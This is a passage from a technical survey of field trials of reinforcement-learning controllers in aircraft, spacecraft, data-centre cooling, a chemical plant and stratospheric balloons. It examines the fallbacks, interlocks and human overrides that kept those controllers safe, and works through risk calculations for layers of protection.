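The X-62A has also carried an override with a formal guarantee behind it. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a system that gradually mixes a safe manoeuvre into the pilot's commands, where a safety trip would cut the controller off. It needs a model of the aircraft, a backup manoeuvre such as returning to level flight, and a function h that gives the margin to a limit and turns negative when the aircraft breaks it. From the current state x, the system simulates the backup manoeuvre for the next T seconds and computes

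h_I(x) = min{ h_b(φ_b(T, x)), min h(φ_b(θ, x)) for θ from 0 to T }

Here φ_b(θ, x) is the predicted state after θ seconds of the backup manoeuvre. The first term uses another function, h_b, to check that the aircraft ends up in the backup's own, smaller safe set. The second term is the smallest safety margin during the manoeuvre. If h_I is zero or more, the backup manoeuvre can still keep the aircraft safe.

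Suppose the limit is an altitude floor of 10,000 feet and the jet is diving through 12,000. If a pull-up started now would bottom out at 10,400 feet, the smallest margin is 400 feet, even though the jet is still 2,000 feet above the floor. As that margin shrinks, the system moves a blending parameter λ from 0, where the pilot has full control, towards 1, where the backup does.

In five flights covering 14 test scenarios, the pilot deliberately tried to break limits on g-force, altitude and position, and the system enforced all of them. The theorem behind the system applies to a model of the aircraft, so these flights are useful evidence that the model was good enough for the real aircraft in those scenarios. A human flew these tests, whereas *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related override with a neural network trained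 by reinforcement learning, in a simulation of the X-62A. The override also kept the network within its limits, but a simulation cannot reveal errors in its own aircraft model.

### Two controllers in orbit

Spacecraft engineers have usually preferred simple control laws that they can analyse mathematically, because a mistake can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The European project HOPAS developed a reinforcement-learning controller for the OPS-SAT satellite, but tested full closed-loop control only in simulation and on the ground. In 2025, two teams went beyond ground tests, using vehicles on which a mistake was unlikely to do much harm.

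On 27 May 2025, a learned controller commanded the force and torque of Astrobee for about seven minutes. Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, about 30 cm wide, that uses fans to fly around inside the International Space Station. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing* and believe it was the first of its kind in space. They had trained the controller in simulation, then checked it in NASA's simulator and on a robot that floated on air bearings over a granite table. In orbit, Astrobee undocked, moved half a metre at a time and turned 20 degrees each way.

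The Astrobee robot failed to dock on its first attempt. Its position error exceeded the thresholds set for the learned controller, so its error detection automatically switched to the robot's normal controller, which held it in place. A human operator started a second attempt, and the robot docked even though the signal to the ground had dropped out.

That is a real example of a fallback working in flight, which the X-62A record does not contain. Chapin and colleagues could not determine the cause of the failure, but they suspected an error in the robot's estimate of its own position. The normal controller also uses that estimate, so if the estimate had been badly wrong for longer, the normal controller would have been relying on bad information after the switch too.

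The learned controller was also less accurate than the normal one in the undocking manoeuvre, though it stayed within the limits for success. Chapin and colleagues think the potential benefit lies in training for a wide range of conditions, and they acknowledge that verifiable safety guarantees will need further research.

The second test took place on InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite built by two German universities. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained a network to turn the satellite by changing the speed of three small internal wheels. When a wheel speeds up in one direction, the satellite turns in the other. On 30 October 2025 the network brought the satellite to within one degree of its target in 114 seconds and held it there for more than four and a half minutes. In December it completed seven manoeuvres in one session, each in 44 to 96 seconds. The network also coped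 with a fault that its training had not included, in which the wheels sometimes took up to 20 seconds to respond after start-up. Djebko and colleagues measured the satellite's direction with its own gyroscopes, without an accurate outside reference, so the true error may have been somewhat larger.

The main danger was spinning too fast, which could strain the antennas and disrupt communications and power. The team addressed it with a "Safety Cage" of simple rules:

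- The software clips the wheel speeds to 1,500 rpm on two axes and 700 rpm on the third, and limits how quickly the network can change them.
- A separate module switches the network off if the satellite turns faster than 20 degrees per second on any axis.
- An experiment lasts no more than 15 minutes.

Each of the first two rules protects against something the other does not. The masses and dimensions behind the paper's inertia figures imply that a satellite starting at rest could reach about 12 degrees per second on one of the first two axes with its wheel at the limit. It could reach about 24 on the third axis, so clipping alone is not enough there. The original limit of 500 rpm would have kept the third axis to about 17. Clipping also limits how much spin a wheel can pass to the satellite when it loses power after a shutdown.

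After a shutdown, the satellite does nothing until an operator resets it. It has solar panels on all its long sides, so it still gains energy while tumbling. By contrast, even Astrobee needed a working controller to hold its position in the cabin.

### What aviation rules allow

These trials did not need the approval that a learned controller would need on a civil airliner or a commercial drone. F3269, from the standards body ASTM International, is the standard that comes closest to describing how they worked. ASTM published it in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and widened it to other aircraft in 2021. It requires run-time assurance around functions too complex to assure by conventional means. The monitor, switch and recovery function (the fallback) have to meet the level of assurance that the hazard demands, but the complex function does not. In principle, this allows a controller trained by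 reinforcement learning, or even one that keeps learning in flight, provided that the recovery function can deal with anything the controller does.

Rules for assuring the learned part itself are narrower and mostly unfinished. In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it links to the EU's AI Act. They cover systems that assist people and those that work in a team with them, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. They apply to supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA intends to add reinforcement learning later. A second proposal, due in 2026, was to add the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. In its existing guidance, from March 2024, EASA assumes that developers finish training a model before approval and then freeze it, which would exclude the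 F-15 networks.

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on machine learning in aviation since 2019. Its main document, an industry standard called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is meant to guide developers in building and assuring systems that use machine learning, but it is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. The committee plans to cover reinforcement learning in a separate report on what the standard leaves out, due in June 2027.

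## What keeps a data centre safe when a learned controller runs its cooling?

Learned controllers have gone further in cooling than in aviation, and by 2018 Google had one directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. Google kept the older rule-based control system, which checked the learned controller's commands and could take over at any time. Most of the safety case rests on that arrangement, which works largely because temperatures in a conventional server hall change slowly.

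The worst likely outcome is damaged hardware and interrupted service. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give 32°C as the limit for one standard class of server and warn that exceeding it may shut the server down. Heat can also damage chips permanently, according to CoreWeave's *Liquid Cooling for AI Data Centers*. Meta (2022) says a single miscalculation in a live data centre could cause a loss of power. An outage can be very expensive, but an overheated server hall doesn't usually put anyone in physical danger.

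### From recommendations to direct control

Google's first system only gave advice. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks trained on records from thousands of sensors. One group predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy used by the whole building divided by the energy used by its computers. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that a recommendation would not break an operating limit.

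Operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out themselves. Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the operators found this too much work and asked for similar savings without it. The new version repeated the following cycle every five minutes.

1. Software in the cloud took a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors.
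2. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software discarded actions that broke the operators' safety constraints or in which it had low confidence. From the rest, it chose those with the lowest predicted energy use.
4. It sent the chosen actions to the data centre.
5. The local control system checked them against its own constraints and carried them out.

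The savings reported for the two versions, 40% and about 30%, are not comparable. The 40% is the drop in cooling energy when Google followed the 2016 recommendations in a live test. This drop cut PUE overhead, the energy a building uses beyond what its computers need, by 15%. In a building with a PUE of 1.10, a 15% cut in overhead would save about 1.4% of the building's total energy use.

The 30% is an improvement in energy used per unit of cooling, compared with records from before direct control. The developers report that the improvement was 12% at launch and reached about 30% after nine months. Gamble and Gao credit the growing amount of training data, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as changes in the equipment. They also say they deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range, which gave up some of the possible savings.

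### What each safeguard covers

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms and describe most of them in a single phrase each. The right-hand column below gives the kind of failure each mechanism is suited to catch.

| Mechanism | Failure it covers |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimates, which eliminate low-confidence actions | Conditions or actions unlike those in the training data |
| Two-layer verification, in the cloud and at the site | An unsafe choice by the networks or an error in the cloud software |
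| Continuous monitoring for broken constraints | An approved action that turns out badly |
| Automatic failover to a neutral state | Further bad commands after a constraint has been broken |
| Smooth transfer during failover | A sudden change in the equipment at the handover |
| Constant communication between cloud and site | A lost connection |
| Rules and heuristics as backup | Loss of the learned controller for any reason |
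| Human override at any time | A problem that an operator notices and the software misses |

The local check can reject a setpoint outside its permitted range, but a setpoint within that range can still be wrong for the day's weather or server load. Monitoring and the backup rules then have to keep the hall cool. These safeguards would still work if Google removed the uncertainty estimates. The design resembles Simplex, but Gamble and Gao don't prove that the switch to the backup rules always comes early enough, or report how often that switch has happened.

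### Three hours of random exploration

Google also let a controller learn by experimenting on a working server floor. Lazic, Lu and colleagues, in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, a 2018 paper, describe a field trial on many dozens of air-handling units, which blow cold air past the servers. For three hours the controller varied each unit's fan speed and water valve at random, within limits:

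u_next = max(u_min, min(u_max, u + v))

Here u is the current fan speed or valve opening, and v is a random change no larger than a fixed step. Suppose a fan may run at 40–80% of full speed. If it is at 78% and v is +4 percentage points, its speed rises only to 80%. The researchers based the real limits on past operation and capped the size of each change to protect the hardware.

The controller used these three hours of data to fit a linear model that predicted temperatures and air pressures from the previous two and a half minutes of data. It then used model-predictive control. Every 30 seconds, it took fresh readings, worked out the series of commands predicted to best meet its objective, and carried out only the first.

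The controller had absolute limits on fans and valves but not on temperature. It penalised temperature errors with the term q(x − x_target)², where x is a temperature and q a weight, so an error of two degrees was penalised four times as heavily as an error of one. Nothing in the calculation ruled out a large error. Wang and colleagues also criticise the method for not explicitly addressing thermal constraints. The controller used the median reading from each group of sensors, which protects against a broken sensor but could hide a single hot rack.

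Ordinary operating records were poor training data. A model trained on a week of them held temperatures and pressures less accurately than the one trained on three hours of exploration, despite having 56 times as much data. The old controllers had kept the temperature of the air leaving each unit at a fixed offset from that of the incoming water, so a model could learn that pattern without learning what the valves and fans do.

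Lazic and colleagues estimate that their method could cut server-floor cooling costs by about 9%. They compared about a day of data from their method with a week of data from the old controllers, which cost less to run when the servers were lightly loaded and the incoming water was cool. They acknowledge that a precise figure would require longer experiments.

### Trials in two commercial buildings

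*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a more careful comparison, which tested a learned controller on the chillers, pumps and cooling towers of a university campus and then of a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. The researchers worked at DeepMind, Google and Trane, which provided the buildings' management systems. They describe their main algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres, so their paper is a useful guide to how that system probably worked. However, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source.

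The learned controller and the existing rules alternated daily for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar weather and demand, and found that the learned controller used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the complex. The daily alternation makes these figures more convincing than Google's 30%, although the developers again measured the results themselves.

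The controller had to satisfy 59 constraints on its commands and 24 on what the sensors would later show. Every five minutes it generated up to 100,000 candidate actions that met all 59. Ten neural networks then predicted the energy use and the 24 sensor values for each candidate. For an upper limit u, a candidate survived only if

μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average prediction, σ is the spread among the ten networks, and α sets the degree of caution (here 1). Take a limit of 45°F (7°C) on the water supply. A prediction of 44.2°F with a spread of 0.5 passes, because the sum is 44.7. With a spread of 1.0 the sum is 45.2, and the controller rejects the action.

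The software could therefore guarantee the 59 constraints on commands, while the other 24 held only if the predictions were right. The building managers tolerated small violations of those 24, and such violations were about as common under the learned controller as under the old rules. The learned controller also experimented on the live plant, choosing a promising but uncertain action 5% of the time, or about 14 times a day.

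Trane's operator had to flip a switch before the controller could act. Control returned automatically to the old rules if the controller broke a constraint by more than the tolerated amount or found no permitted action. Either company could also turn it off by hand, but only Trane could turn it back on.

The trials ran into several problems:

- **The networks ignored the actions.** The old rules had rarely varied their commands, so early networks could predict energy use from the conditions alone. Ten networks with the same blind spot may agree closely, in which case the spread gives no warning. The team found the fault by testing the networks on a few dozen known relationships, such as the extra energy that too many chillers use at low demand. They then chose the inputs by hand and trained only on data from the learned controller's own operation.
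- **The constraints conflicted.** The building managers had never had to write their requirements as exact inequalities. Some combinations left no permitted action, and some limits were so tight that the old rules broke them too.
- **The sensors were unreliable.** Some were stuck, some jumped suddenly, and some reported in different units from the constraints. In some cases a chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply, so the controller learned to request 47°F to get 45°F. This saved energy, but if a technician had corrected the chiller's thermometer, the same request would have produced water 2°F over the limit until the controller adapted.
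- **Some decisions lasted too long.** A chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, while the networks looked only 15 minutes ahead. The engineers therefore left the number of running chillers to hand-written rules.

Luo and colleagues could not say how much each fix helped, because the trials were too short to test them separately.

### Why a fallback has time to work

Air, water and machinery heat up slowly, which leaves time to correct a bad command. Suppose a server hall is at 25°C, its servers tolerate 32°C, and a bad command makes the temperature rise by half a degree a minute. A monitor set to 28°C will trip after six minutes. If the backup controller then needs another five minutes to stop the rise, the hall peaks at no more than 30.5°C. In this example, a learned controller that acts every five minutes can give a very bad command and leave it in place for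 a whole cycle without causing harm.

The fallback is also easier to design than an aircraft's, because it is usually the controller that ran the cooling before the learned one was installed. Extra cooling is nearly always safe, and its main drawback is higher electricity use. Process plants have more independent layers of protection because they must also guard against fires and toxic leaks.

A command with long-lasting effects can still cause problems after the fallback takes over. If a learned controller shut down a chiller just before demand rose, the old rules might have to wait up to two hours to restart it. Luo and colleagues left that decision to hand-written rules, which makes the handover safer as well as making prediction easier.

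### Who runs learned cooling control now?

Meta has used reinforcement learning to control airflow into some of its server halls since 2021. According to Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), the controller cut fan energy by 20% and water use by 4% on average in one pilot region, and the company was extending it to other existing data centres. Meta trained the controller in a physics-based simulator because experiments on a live site could have overheated the servers.

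Meta's learned controller chooses only the airflow setpoint, while the building management system runs the equipment and has separate loops for temperature and humidity. The air must stay between 65 and 85°F (18 and 30°C), and Meta reports that temperatures never went out of specification.

In a production data centre, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, ran 2,000 hours of trials with a controller trained on past records. They report 14–21% less cooling energy and no safety violations. Their reward function subtracts a weighted penalty for each cold-aisle sensor:

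ln(1 + e^(T − ρ))

where T is the temperature and ρ the safety threshold. Before weighting, the penalty is 0.05 at three degrees below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 3.05 at three degrees above it. This makes overheating costly to the controller without forbidding it.

Wang and colleagues found in simulation that controllers trained with such penalties still often broke temperature limits while learning. Correcting each unsafe command before it took effect reduced the violations by 94.5–99%. A more recent proposal, *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026), would replace each unsafe command with the nearest permitted one and test each controller in a simulated copy of the data centre before using it. *LC-Opt* (2025) recommends adding a period in shadow mode, in which the controller reads live data and engineers log its choices without carrying them out.

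NTT Data and Daikin planned to start a proof of concept in July 2026 for a system that predicts server temperatures and adjusts the cooling to match, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*.

### Liquid cooling leaves less time

Data centres built for AI are moving away from air cooling. According to Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026), most of the company's newest data centres use liquid cooling, so the results from its air-cooled halls don't carry over directly. Thousands of AI chips can go from idle to full power within seconds, but a conventional controller responds three to five minutes late because it acts only after the coolant warms up.

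Phaidra (2026), which sells cooling software, announced in March that it had tested a reinforcement-learning controller on this problem in working data centres, including CoreWeave's. The controller monitors the electrical power going into the racks and adjusts the coolant units in under ten seconds. Phaidra claims in *Liquid Cooling Agent* that this cut temperature spikes from 5–6°C to about 1°C. Phaidra and CoreWeave are now extending the controller across CoreWeave's liquid-cooled data centres. CoreWeave confirms that it uses AI agents to manage heat but does not describe the limits on their commands.

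Phaidra argues that smaller spikes let operators save energy by running the coolant warmer. That would use up some of the margin that a conventional fallback needs. Suppose an operator raises the coolant temperature by 4°C because the learned controller has cut spikes by about that much. If the learned controller fails during a jump in load, the conventional fallback would allow a 5–6°C spike in coolant that is already 4°C warmer. The chips would probably slow down to protect themselves, as they already do when conventional cooling lags. That safeguard does not depend on the cooling controller, but it interrupts the data centre's work.

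## Who can overrule a learned controller in a chemical plant?

Since 2022, a controller trained by reinforcement learning has moved two valves on a distillation column at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Fixed limits restrict its commands, operators can switch it off, and alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment keep working whatever it does. In Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, Yoshiro Sakura, manager of the company's production technology department, says that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Providing a fallback is harder here than in a data centre. Google could return to an older automatic controller, but the operators at Yokkaichi had been adjusting these valves by hand because no automatic controller did it well enough.

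Nearly everything public about the column comes from people with a stake in it. Sakura was speaking at a conference run by Yokogawa, which supplied the controller and sponsored Control Global's coverage. The other main sources are Yokogawa's interviews with plant staff and the press releases it issued jointly with the plant's owner. The closest to an outside account is the Liaison Council of Three Ministries' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021), a Japanese government document. It describes the design before the controller had direct control and probably relies on the companies' own records.

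### Two valves on a butadiene column

Butadiene is a flammable gas used to make synthetic rubber. The column separates it from other hydrocarbons that boil at nearly the same temperature. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the column's liquid level steady and to save steam by using as much waste heat as possible. If the level swung too far, the product could fail its specification. Rain or snow could upset the balance by suddenly changing the air temperature.

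The plant had tried to automate the job, but neither PID control nor advanced process control (APC) could manage these two valves. PID, the standard feedback method, corrects a valve according to the size, duration and rate of change of the error. APC uses a model to predict how the process will respond and gives setpoints to the PID loops. Sakura said the company didn't want to replace PID or APC where they already worked, so it looked for a task that still needed frequent human action.

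Yokogawa's algorithm is called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). The company developed it with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology from a method for training robots, and presented it in *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (2018). *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) describes a closely related algorithm and explains the main ideas. "Factorial" means that the algorithm splits up the possible actions. Ten valves with five moves each allow nearly 10 million combinations, but only 50 single-valve moves. The kernel part estimates how good an unfamiliar state is from similar states the algorithm has already seen. Dynamic policy programming changes the controller gradually, which keeps learning stable when there are few samples.

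FKDPP needs only about 30 learning trials, according to Chemical Processing's podcast *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025). Its guest, Yokogawa consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan, says training penalises the controller for moving the process away from its target. This discourages bad behaviour but doesn't rule it out, as with the temperature penalties in some cooling controllers. The companies don't claim a formal guarantee in their accounts.

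### From advice to direct control

The project began in August 2020, when the plant still belonged to the chemical company JSR. Engineers trained the controller on a simulator, then used past operating data to check what it would have done, including when problems occurred. They retrained it if they couldn't explain its behaviour or if the energy saving was unclear.

At first the controller only recommended valve settings, within a permitted range. For six months, operators chose which settings to accept and typed them into the distributed control system (DCS), the network of computers that runs the plant. This tested more than shadow mode would have, because the accepted settings changed the column. But the operators were filtering out settings they distrusted, and direct control would remove that filter. The published accounts don't give the share of settings operators rejected, which would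 have been very useful to know.

The controller then ran the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Sakura reports no manual takeover and no product outside specification. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several calls during the run from operators who asked whether they could stop the AI, because they were nervous about it doing things with the valves that they had not thought of. Since nobody took over, they must have left it running each time, so the unbroken run partly reflects decisions not to intervene. The calls also suggest that operators who were able to stop the controller didn't feel free to do so without asking.

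The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown and ran for about a year, during which outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C between winter and summer. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control, counting only the steam used to maintain the liquid level. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Sakura now counts more than four years of operation without problems caused by the model, one of the longest reported records of routine service for a learned controller.

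It is unclear whether one controller produced the whole record. Yokogawa's 2023 release says that the same model could stay in use after the plant was modified during maintenance, but its interview article describes a new, more stable version that went into use in April 2022, after the shutdown.

If dangerous errors happen at random and at a constant rate, four years without a dangerous error rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate higher than about one every 16 months. Such a record can't show that a serious accident will happen less than once in thousands of years, so evidence for that has to come from the equipment around the controller.

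### What can stop the controller

Each of the safeguards at Yokkaichi acts at a different point:

- **Rule-based limits** restrict the settings the controller can request, much like the local checks in Google's data centres.
- **Operators** can stop the controller and return to normal DCS operation. Yokogawa (2022) reports that the companies also planned in advance how to respond if the AI malfunctioned.
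- **Alarms** in the DCS warn operators when a measurement leaves its normal range.
- **Interlocks** block or stop an operation when fixed conditions are not met.
- **Emergency shutdown and fire protection systems** work alongside the DCS to prevent accidents.

Yokogawa's DCS, CENTUM VP, manages the learned controller's operation and also contains various interlocks, so a fault in it might affect the controller and some of its safeguards at once. The published accounts don't specify which shutdown functions protect this column or whether those functions have their own sensors.

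### How much can a control system claim?

Process engineers call this arrangement layers of protection. Each layer is a separate chance to stop an upset from becoming an accident. The main standard, IEC 61511 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2003), puts the control system in the innermost layer. Around it are systems that prevent accidents, then systems that limit the damage, and finally emergency response by the plant and the local community.

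The standard sets two limits for ordinary control systems that engineers have not built to its safety requirements.

1. When a control system counts as protection, its risk reduction factor must be below 10. In other words, analysts have to assume that it fails to stop more than one in ten of the upsets it is supposed to deal with.
2. When a control system is a possible cause of trouble, analysts may not assume that its dangerous failures are rarer than 1 in 100,000 per hour. That works out at about one every 11 years.

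According to the safety consultancy Kenexis, the current edition has the same ceiling and allows at most two control-system items per accident scenario, which must be independent. Kenexis explains that engineers who assume a failure rate below the standard's limit are in effect treating the controller as safety equipment, so it must meet the standard's requirements for such equipment.

Designers can claim much more risk reduction for a safety trip than for a controller. IEC standards grade trips by safety integrity level (SIL). SIL 1 covers risk reduction factors from 10 to 100, SIL 2 from 100 to 1,000, and SIL 3 from 1,000 to 10,000. Designers have to justify the level they claim with evidence about the hardware, software and testing.

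A learned controller that runs through an ordinary DCS would be subject to the same limits. Better training and years of good service wouldn't raise its credit to 10 or more. If the controller caused the upset, analysts should give it no credit for stopping that upset.

The *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), from Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries, take a similar approach. If independent systems already provide the safety, developers may not need to set a safety requirement for the learned part. Otherwise, other safeguards have to reduce the safety requirement for the learned part to SIL 1 or to no SIL. The council adds that applying the guidelines does not imply conformance to IEC 61511.

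Yokogawa vice president Hiroshi Tanoguchi says in Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* that his company checked the ENEOS model with reference to these guidelines. The check was less independent than it may appear because, according to Yokogawa's interview article, the Yokogawa manager who proposed the project and JSR's head of production engineering had worked together on the committee that wrote guidelines of this kind for the economy ministry.

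### A worked example

Suppose that a column has one upset a year that could burst a vessel if nothing stopped it. An operator who hears the alarm fails to correct the problem 1 time in 10. An interlock fails 1 time in 100, and so does a relief valve, which opens by itself when the pressure gets too high. These figures are assumptions, not data from Yokkaichi. If the three layers fail independently, the accident rate is

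1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year

or 1 accident in 100,000 years. The calculation gives no credit to the learned controller. It would come out the same if the controller were a simple feedback loop or a person turning a valve, as long as the number of upsets stayed the same.

Now suppose the learned controller causes ten upsets a year. The layers are as reliable as before, but they are needed ten times as often, so accidents become ten times as frequent, at 1 in 10,000 years. A proof for a Simplex monitor holds however often the learned controller misbehaves, but in a layers-of-protection calculation every additional upset adds risk, so training and testing still matter for safety.

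Shared causes can do more harm than a bad controller. Suppose that the controller, the alarm and the interlock all read the same level gauge, and that one upset in ten starts because the gauge sticks. The controller then acts on a false reading, the operator hears no alarm, and the interlock sees nothing wrong. Only the relief valve is left:

0.1 × 1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per year

That is 1 accident in 1,000 years. The other nine in ten upsets add very little to that rate. The IEC therefore allows control and safety functions to share a device whose failure could both cause an upset and disable the protection only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

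Safety equipment can also fail together from a cause unrelated to the controller. IEC gives the example of deposits that could block both a relief valve and the sensors of a safety system. If a tenth of the interlock's failures came from deposits that also blocked the relief valve, both would fail together about 1 time in 925, instead of the 1 in 10,000 expected if their failures were independent.

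| Assumption | Accident frequency |
|---|---|
| One upset a year, all layers independent | 1 in 100,000 years |
| Ten upsets a year | 1 in 10,000 years |
| Operator never responds correctly | 1 in 10,000 years |
| Deposits cause a tenth of failures in both interlock and relief valve | About 1 in 9,000 years |
| One upset in ten starts with a gauge that alarm and interlock also use | About 1 in 1,000 years |
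| Ten upsets a year and operator never responds correctly | 1 in 1,000 years |

### Several learned controllers at a gas plant

Yokogawa has since put FKDPP into a much larger plant. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025), which draws on material from the companies, describes several coordinated controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers run a unit that uses an amine solution to absorb acid gases, such as hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, from natural gas. Steam then drives the gases out of the solution so that the plant can reuse it.

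Yokogawa again trained the controllers on a simulator and connected them to CENTUM VP to use the plant's existing safety functions. It introduced them in three phases, one part of the process at a time. In early results, the plant used 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, but in October 2025 the companies were still evaluating the system in detail.

These savings could also reduce the safety margin. Hydrogen sulphide is highly toxic, and a unit that uses too little amine or steam may leave too much of it in the gas. The controllers can also disturb one another, since a change one makes upstream affects the conditions for the next. Gas Processing News calls the controllers coordinated but doesn't explain how they resolve conflicts. An analyst couldn't count them as separate layers of protection if they all depended on the same control system.

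The three ministries' summary also covers a system from ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks that uses supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. It learns from past data to predict product properties and flows, and it sends its settings to the plant without an operator's approval. The developers limit the settings to a safe range and leave the interlocks and safety valves in place. They also want the system to warn operators when conditions are outside those it was trained on. Operators could use such a warning to decide when to stop trusting the controller, if the system reliably recognises unfamiliar conditions.

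FKDPP was also tried in a brewery, where Gopalakrishnan says it cut a craft beer's fermentation time from 336 to 240 hours.

### Can the operators still take over?

One of the plant's staff told Yokogawa that they had no worries about the AI because, if things went wrong, they could stop it and go back to normal DCS operation. For these two valves, normal operation meant an experienced person making an adjustment every 15 minutes, or about 32 times in an eight-hour shift. Tanoguchi says that after the switch to the learned controller, "the operator did not need to do anything". The fallback therefore depends on a skill that operators no longer practice every day.

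The companies present the reduction in manual work as a safety benefit, and in part it probably is, because operators have fewer chances to make errors and more time to watch the rest of the plant. ENEOS Materials also expects experienced staff to retire, so some of their skill would have been lost anyway. One employee said people could learn from watching the controller make moves they would never have thought of.

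Watching the controller is different practice from running the column by hand, though, and unusual moves are hard to supervise. An operator who sees an unexpected valve change has to decide whether it is a clever response to the weather or the start of a fault. During the 35-day run, operators were worried enough to phone someone. According to Yokogawa's interview article, they now feel comfortable leaving the valves to FKDPP. Four uneventful years are a good reason for that confidence, but they may also make people slower to suspect a problem. The companies' accounts give no figures for how quickly operators notice a fault or how well they now control the column by hand.

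In the worked example, the accident rate would rise tenfold if operators never responded correctly, but no further, because the interlock and relief valve would still be there. Losing operators' skill would probably affect production sooner than safety. An interlock can shut down a column without expert help, but running the column efficiently without the learned controller requires someone who knows how.

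Operators can practice manual control regularly without using much more steam. If the controller uses 40% less steam than a person does, an hour of manual control uses about two-thirds more steam than an hour of automatic control. Running the column by hand for one of the 21 eight-hour shifts in a week would raise the steam used to maintain its level that week by about 3%.

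## What protected balloons, fusion plasmas and traffic in reinforcement-learning field trials?

Engineers have also tried reinforcement learning on stratospheric balloons, fusion plasmas and about 100 cars on a motorway in Tennessee. In the fusion experiments, they trained the policy (the rule that turns readings into commands) with penalties that steered it away from known dangers. As with the cooling controllers, such penalties discourage dangerous commands but can't block them. The balloons and cars had separate software that could block them. The fusion experiments seem to have relied mainly on machines that could survive a failure.

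### Balloons over the Pacific

Loon, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, flew balloons about 20 km up to provide mobile-phone coverage in remote areas and after disasters. A balloon could control only its altitude, pumping in air to sink or releasing air to rise, so it steered by moving between winds that blew in different directions. Its task, called station-keeping, was to stay within 50 km of a point on the ground.

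In *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020) trained a policy to steer stratospheric balloons. *Autonomous balloons take flight with AI*, a commentary by Osprey, an atmospheric physicist who had reviewed the paper, explains that the policy used local wind measurements, forecasts and a few facts about the balloon to choose whether to rise, sink or do nothing. Wind data are sparse at that height, so the researchers added random noise to historical records to cover more of the winds a balloon might plausibly meet. Training took tens of millions of simulated flight hours.

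*Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) describes two flight tests of a learned policy meant to replace the balloon controller StationSeeker. Candido was Loon's chief technology officer and had helped build StationSeeker. In July 2019, one balloon flew over Peru with the learned policy while another flew nearby with StationSeeker, and the learned policy kept its balloon closer to the target throughout. A newer version then flew a group of balloons over the Pacific for 39 days and nearly 3,000 flight hours, with an average of about three in the air at a time. It kept them in range more often than StationSeeker did and used less power. StationSeeker tended to head straight for the target, fly past it and have to turn back, while the learned policy drifted slowly inside the permitted circle.

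Loon then moved the policy from field trials into routine service, but only briefly, because the company closed in 2021. *Loon Library* (Alexander, Alvidrez and colleagues, 2021) says it closed because becoming commercially viable had proved slower and riskier than hoped.

Osprey warns that the system might struggle outside the Pacific, because wind disturbances from high latitudes probably made station-keeping easier during the test. StationSeeker may also have been too easy to beat. Bellemare and colleagues wrote that the task's difficulties "rule out the use of conventional control techniques", but Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025) disagree in *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*. Their model-predictive controller, which plans a route and revises it during the flight, spent up to 24% more time in range than Loon's policy. The gain was 1.8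 hours a day, so Loon's policy must have managed about 7.5 hours. They compared the two only in simulation, and their controller needs more computing power in flight. However, it helps assurance by letting engineers inspect a planned route before the balloon follows it.

### What the balloons' safety layer could do

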